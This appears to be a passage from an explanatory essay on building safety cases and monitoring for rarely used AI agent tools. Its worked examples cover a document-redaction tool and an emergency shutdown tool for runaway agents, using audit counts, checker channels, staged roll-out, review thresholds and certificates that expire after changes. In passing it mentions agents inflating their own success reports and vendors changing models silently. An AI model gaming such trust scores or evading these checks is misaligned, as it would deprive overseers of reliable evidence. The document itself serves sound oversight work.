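An operator can't wait for a marketplace to run such a test before deciding what to do with the redaction tool. In the safety case, the operator has to state how much harm the tool could do, in terms a sceptical reader would accept, but can claim less when the evidence is thin. In live monitoring, each time an agent calls the tool, the operator has to either release the document unchecked or have a person check it first, however thin the evidence is.

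### How rare use limits risk

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that risk is generally the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. In the invented example, the platform calls the tool once in 20,000 requests, and the 12 clean audits allow a failure probability of up to 22% at 95% confidence. Multiplying the two gives at most about 11 failures per million requests. Even a tool that leaked every document would cause only 50 failures per million requests, so the operator could have claimed "at most 50" before the first audit.

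The same calculation works in reverse. Dividing the number of leaks the safety case allows by the number of calls gives the tool's maximum acceptable failure probability per call.

| Leaks allowed per million requests | Failure probability the tool must meet | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | any | none |
| about 11 | about 22% | 12 |
| 5 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 | 2% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 299 |
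| 0.001 | 0.002% | about 150,000 |

The 1% grade corresponds to 0.5 leaks per million requests, which may be stricter than the safety case requires. If five leaks per million are tolerable, the operator needs only 17 more clean audits.

To set a tolerable failure rate for each component, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from a target for the whole system. They search systematically for hazards, then work out each component's limit using fault trees, which trace a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it. To decide what overall risk is acceptable, they suggest comparing the system with people or with systems that don't use AI. They call this comparison the most practical method for now and don't expect a definitive one while the technology is changing so fast.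 If people who redact by hand leak a name in 2% of documents, the tool would need 149 clean audits to show that it is no worse.

The calculation also assumes that the platform will keep calling the tool once in 20,000 requests. If a law firm signs up and use rises tenfold, the upper bound from the same 12 audits rises to 110 leaks per million requests. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of templates for safety arguments, note that a claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption. The operator should therefore write the rate of use into the safety case and set an alarm on it, since counting calls takes much less work than auditing them.

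### When rare use does not limit risk

Some harms are unacceptable even at a very low frequency. If a court used the tool to hide the names of protected witnesses, the operator might allow only one leak per billion requests, the last row of the table. Supporting that claim would take 250 years, even if the operator audited every use. Salako and Muhammad explain that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is whether the people involved can still prevent the harm, which is hard once a name has leaked because nobody can make its readers forget it.

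The component's role matters too. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish safety claims from reliability claims because safety depends on the system, the environment and the hazards present. Counting different errors as the same failure hides the different hazards they create. For example, a road-sign detector that misses a stop sign may send a car into a junction at speed, while one that applies an exit-lane sign to the main carriageway may make the car brake on a motorway.

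Averages over all requests are most misleading for emergency tools. Suppose a shutdown tool runs twice a year on the same platform and has also passed 12 tests. It might fail in 22% of emergencies, yet the bound on its failure rate averaged over all requests is one in 27 million. Every one of those failures would happen while a runaway agent was active, so the safety case should give the failure probability per emergency.

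Rare tools can also add up. If a platform has 400 tools and each is called once in 20,000 requests, 2% of its requests go to tools that may all be ungraded. A team that dismisses each tool as negligible in its safety case would miss this total.

### Excluding the tool or checking its output

The operator can withdraw the tool, but somebody still has to redact the 50 documents. If people do it and miss a name in 2% of them, the platform still has one leak per million requests, and the operator needs evidence for the 2% figure too.

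A narrower restriction may be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby list small, well-defined operating conditions as one way to reduce the trust placed in a system's AI. If one document in ten is a scan and the tool fails only on scans, rejecting scans prevents every leak and turns away a tenth of the traffic. But the operator first has to find out that the tool fails on scans, and 12 audits would include only one or two scans.

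Bloomfield and Rushby's main advice is to surround AI components with simpler systems that catch their errors. They compare this to earlier methods for using "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree" in critical systems, a term that also fits an ungraded tool. Salako and Muhammad describe one such design for self-driving cars, in which one channel proposes an action, a checker approves or rejects it, and a low-risk fallback can take over. On the platform, the tool would redact a document, a pattern-matching program would search the result for account numbers and known customer names, and a person would handle anything the program flagged.

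If the checker catches 90% of the tool's leaks, the bound falls from 11 leaks per million requests to 1.1. Getting almost as low without the checker would take 137 more clean audits. Planted leaks can test the checker quickly. If it caught all 20 planted leaks, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so the bound for the tool and checker together would be about 1.5 per million. That figure has only 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

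The planted leaks should include smudged scans and other documents that may defeat both programs. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. For the redaction tool, these could reject unfamiliar document types, detect crashes and inspect the output. Each guard can also fail. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about a fire suppression system, which reduces one hazard but introduces another, that it won't work.

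### Creating test demands

The operator can audit live uses of the tool only as fast as they occur, but can also run extra tests on it. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing might establish a failure probability of about one in 1,000 if demanding conditions are met. Testers need a random sample, a reliable test oracle and a realistic environment, and they must rule out effects that build up over time. A tool that stores data between documents, for example, might pass 300 short tests and fail after a month of continuous operation.

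An archive of real documents would meet most of these conditions. If the platform keeps every document it sends to the tool, it will have 600 after a year. Staff can choose 299 of them at random and prepare a correct redaction of each, which takes about as long as auditing 299 uses. When the vendor releases a new version, the operator can run it on all 299 documents overnight and compare the results with the correct redactions. Most of the work of judging the documents is already done by then, and the same redactions can be used to test later versions.

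This works only if next year's documents resemble last year's and the vendor has not tuned the tool on the archive. If the operator tries version after version until one passes, the pass is weaker evidence. The archive also needs the same protection as the audit record, and some customers may refuse to let the platform keep their documents.

The operator can also test difficult documents more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. This is the basic idea of importance sampling, which Salako and Muhammad mention as a way to reach rare, dangerous driving scenarios. Suppose again that a tenth of documents are scans, that the tool fails on a fifth of them and that it never fails on anything else. A random sample of 200 documents would include about 20 scans, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Testing 100 scans and 100 other documents,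 then weighting the scans' failure rate by one-tenth, reduces the standard error to 0.4 points. A random sample would need about 1,200 documents to reach the same standard error.

The correction is accurate only if the weights are. If scans actually make up a fifth of documents, the tool's failure rate is 4%, but the weighted test would still give 2%.

Test demands are the only practical source of evidence for the shutdown tool. One drill each working day would produce 299 test demands in about 14 months. Some drills should run on a busy system while other components are failing, since that is when the platform would need the tool.

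### Deploying in stages

Some evidence about a component can come only from real use, and staged deployment limits how much depends on the component while that evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose managing a roll-out so that the risk stays acceptable and each period of safe operation supports a larger one.

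Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software at all. Suppose an assessor gives probability P to the software having no relevant faults, and q is its failure probability per flight if it does have one. The chance of n flights without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

The result never drops below P, however large n becomes. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software has no such faults can therefore expect at least a 99% chance of a failure-free lifetime. But the public also wants some protection in case the software is faulty, and that has to come from experience. An aircraft type might make 100 million to a billion flights, while tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Rushby and colleagues point out that a regulator needs confidence only in the first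 six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. The paper presents this as a theory of what certifiers do, which still has to be tested with them.

Prior confidence makes the steps much larger. Without it, n failure-free hours give only an even chance of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assessor who starts 95% sure that there are no faults can expect about another 10n. By that estimate, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would be enough for a first year of service involving 100,000 hours.

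They consider it infeasible at present to understand an AI component's internal design well enough, so an operator usually can't defend 95% confidence that the component has no faults. The redaction tool's operator might have the weaker belief used earlier, 80% confidence that the tool fails in at most one use in 10,000. Suppose each stage doubles the clean record, from 12 uses to 24, then 48 and so on up to 384. Under the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief, the first stage has at least a 94% chance of passing without a leak. The last stage, if the tool gets that far, has at least a 93% chance. Going straight from 12 uses to 384 would have a guaranteed chance of only 79%.

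Staging limits the number of documents a bad tool can handle before somebody finds out, but it doesn't improve the tool. A tool that fails on one document in 20 has an 84% chance of leaking at least once in the first two stages, which involve only 36 documents, while people redact the rest. However, the operator has to notice the leak. Unlike a plane crash, a name left in a document may go unnoticed for years, so staff would have to audit every document during the early stages.

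According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises staged deployment when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when the operator starts with justified confidence. They concede that early users face more risk than later ones, but defend this by arguing that the risk must be tolerable from the start. The operator could reduce the early risk by starting with documents whose exposure would do little harm. If those documents are also easier to redact, though, the first stages will provide less evidence about the later ones.

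A leak during a stage ends the clean record, but it also reveals a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety even if some repairs are imperfect. The operator may therefore have good reason to repair the tool and resume at an earlier stage, although the repaired version would still need its own grade.

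### When to review a use

For live monitoring, the definition of risk leads to a simple rule. The operator should have a person review a document before release when

failure probability × harm of a failure > cost of a review

If one leak is as bad as 50 reviews, the cut-off is a failure probability of 1/50, or 2%. The rule needs an estimate of that probability, and the estimate from the 12 clean audits depends on the prior.

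| Prior | Estimate after 12 clean audits | Review at a 2% cut-off? | Clean audits before reviews stop, 2% cut-off | Clean audits before reviews stop, 0.1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, worth 10 observations | 23% | yes | 241 | 4,991 |
| Uniform, worth 2 observations | 7% | yes | 49 | 999 |
| Average of 2%, worth 48 observations | 1.6% | no | 1 | 913 |
| Average of 1%, worth 100 observations | 0.9% | no | none | 901 |

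At a 2% cut-off, the decision depends on the choice of prior. If a leak instead costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the cut-off is 0.1%, and all four priors lead to the same decision. The operator should therefore estimate the harm before arguing about priors, because the choice of prior may not change the decision.

When it does matter, one of the two possible mistakes is easier to correct than the other. An operator who starts with the uniform prior reviews every document, and each review is also an audit. If the tool is good, 37 more clean audits bring the estimate below 2%. This takes about three weeks and costs less than one leak.

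Suppose the operator trusts the 1% average but the tool really fails 7% of the time. It leaks 3.5 times a month, and staff still audit five documents a month after release. Finding one failure in the first few months would raise the estimate, but it would stay below 2%, so reviews would not begin until staff had found two. That would take almost six months on average, and the tool would leak about 20 documents in the meantime. An operator who is unsure which prior to use should therefore begin with reviews.

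The rule assumes that reviewers catch every leak. If they catch 80%, each review prevents less harm and the cut-off rises to 2.5%. The operator can also apply the rule separately to each type of document. In the example where only scans cause leaks, reviewing the scans would prevent every leak for a tenth of the cost of reviewing everything.

The expected cost depends on the average failure probability, so the 22% bound is the wrong number here. An operator who fears a very bad month can assign a higher cost to leaks, which makes the extra caution visible to anyone who checks the calculation.

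### A skill service that keeps two numbers

The operator thus needs an average to decide on reviews and a bound for the safety case. In November 2026, the company Zep AI described a service that keeps both for agent skills. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents the service, which turns records of successful agent runs into written procedures for later agents.

Each skill has a *trust value*, which is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate. Only uses with an independently verified outcome count, so an agent can't raise the value by reporting its own success. Each skill also has a *search weight*, which affects how high it appears in search results:

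(k × n/(n + 1) + s)/(k + t)

Here n is the number of separate task attempts that support the skill, s is the number of times it succeeded in t later verified uses, and k is the weight of the prior, measured in uses. The starting value n/(n + 1) treats a skill as if it had already failed once. It is 50% for a skill with one supporting attempt, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

A skill with one supporting attempt and 12 verified successes has a trust value of 76%. Its search weight is 77% if k is 10 and 93% if k is 2. Chalef and colleagues do not give the value of k, which largely determines how a rarely used skill ranks.

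A separate label shows how mature each skill is. A skill is "provisional" with one supporting attempt and "corroborated" with two or more. It becomes "established" when its trust value reaches a threshold, and a 90% threshold would take 35 verified uses without a failure. Chalef and colleagues admit skills after one success because some procedures run so rarely that a second example might not arrive for a long time. To limit the risk, the service checks these skills more strictly. They may not keep identifiers from the original run, and they apply only to the tools and environments in which it took place.

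This is a sensible compromise because agents can use an untested skill and see that it is untested. But a maintenance job can retire provisional skills that agents don't use, and those may include the rare procedures the rule is meant to preserve.

The paper, whose six authors all work for Zep AI, doesn't test the two-number rule. No experiment compares it with a simpler rule, or provisional skills with corroborated ones. The experiments measure whether the skills help weaker models repeat tasks that a stronger model has already attempted. Pass rates on the three main benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The models chose from a fixed list of skills and never used the search function, so the search weight had no effect on the results. On one benchmark, the stronger model tried each task only once, so many of the 275 skills probably rested on a single success. Reporting results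 for those skills separately would have been a useful start.

### How fast to audit

Auditing every use of the redaction tool instead of one in ten cuts the time needed to reach its 1% grade from 60 months to 6. Both schedules require the same 299 audits, so auditing every use means more work each month but no more in total. Once the tool has its grade, staff can go back to auditing one use in ten.

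New versions make the slow schedule much worse, because a strict operator restarts the count after each one. The table shows the strongest claim a clean record could support by the time the next version arrives.

| Time between versions | Audits at one in ten | Best claim | Audits of every use | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 18% | 150 | 2% |
| 6 months | 30 | 9.5% | 300 | 1% |
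| 12 months | 60 | 4.9% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 60 months | 300 | 1% | 3,000 | 0.1% |

An operator who audits every use needs six months to earn the 1% grade. If a new version arrives every six months, the grade expires as soon as it is earned. With yearly versions, the tool would be ungraded for six months and graded for the next six. If the operator audits only one use in ten, yearly versions would never earn the grade, because collecting 300 audits would take five years and spread them over five versions.

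The operator can choose a grade that fits the release schedule. A grade of "at most 5%" takes only about five weeks if the operator audits every use. Even with a new version every quarter, the tool would then have a grade for about eight weeks out of 13.

Auditing every component at the same rate produces the most evidence about the busiest components, which need it least. Staff can often find time to audit a rarely used component more by auditing a busy one slightly less. Suppose another tool on the platform has 10,000 uses a month, of which staff audit 1,000. Reducing its audits to 955 frees enough time to check all 50 uses of the redaction tool.

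### Certificates that lapse after a change

Several proposals from 2026 would make a certificate lapse when the system changes, and they differ mainly in how much change it takes. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ties each certificate to exact versions of the agent's code, model and formal description of the business domain, so a change to any of them cancels it. The paper's pilot study doesn't test this design requirement.

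Aviation allows some exceptions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. Under DO-330, a change to a tool cancels its approval unless the applicant shows that the change doesn't affect the link between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives. If the redaction tool got a new menu, a similar rule would let it keep its grade as long as the vendor could show that the redaction code hadn't changed. The paper proposes the same default for AI governance documents, which usually have no expiry conditions.

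*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives each profile a period of validity and a machine-readable list of events that cancel it. These events include use in new conditions, actions with more serious consequences, the removal of an important safeguard, and a model change that could alter tested behaviour. If many agents share a platform, a material change to it cancels all their profiles.

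*R-BED* (2026) is more selective. It uses a register that links each piece of evidence to the configuration and conditions that produced it, with an owner and a review date. The response to a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed part. A small change may need only a note in the register, while a larger one may require a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or a new test. This avoids discarding 299 audits because of a new menu. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a method for giving old evidence partial weight, but it does not yet cover software updates.

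A certificate that expires on a fixed date can also prevent a rarely used tool from ever reaching a stricter grade. If only audits from the past 12 months count, auditing one use in ten gives the redaction tool 60 audits, which is enough for a 5% grade but never for a 1% grade.

When a tool's certificate lapses, the tool should return to ungraded status rather than receive a low grade. The operator can then require review of every use again until new evidence arrives. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) automates a similar step for an agent that trades on financial markets. When the experimenters replaced the agent's model, the old evidence no longer supported the claim that the agent traded safely, so the system reduced what the agent could do. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes publishing each suspension in a tamper-evident log, so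 that insurers and regulators see it at the same time as the operator.

All these schemes depend on somebody noticing the change. A vendor that hosts the redaction tool may replace its model without telling the operator, and then no trigger would take effect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic audits and reviews after major changes. Continuing to audit one use in ten would give the operator some protection, but only against large changes. If a silent update raised the tool's failure probability to 20%, the month's five audits would have a 67% chance of catching a leak. If it rose to 2%, twice what the grade allows, the chance would be 10%.
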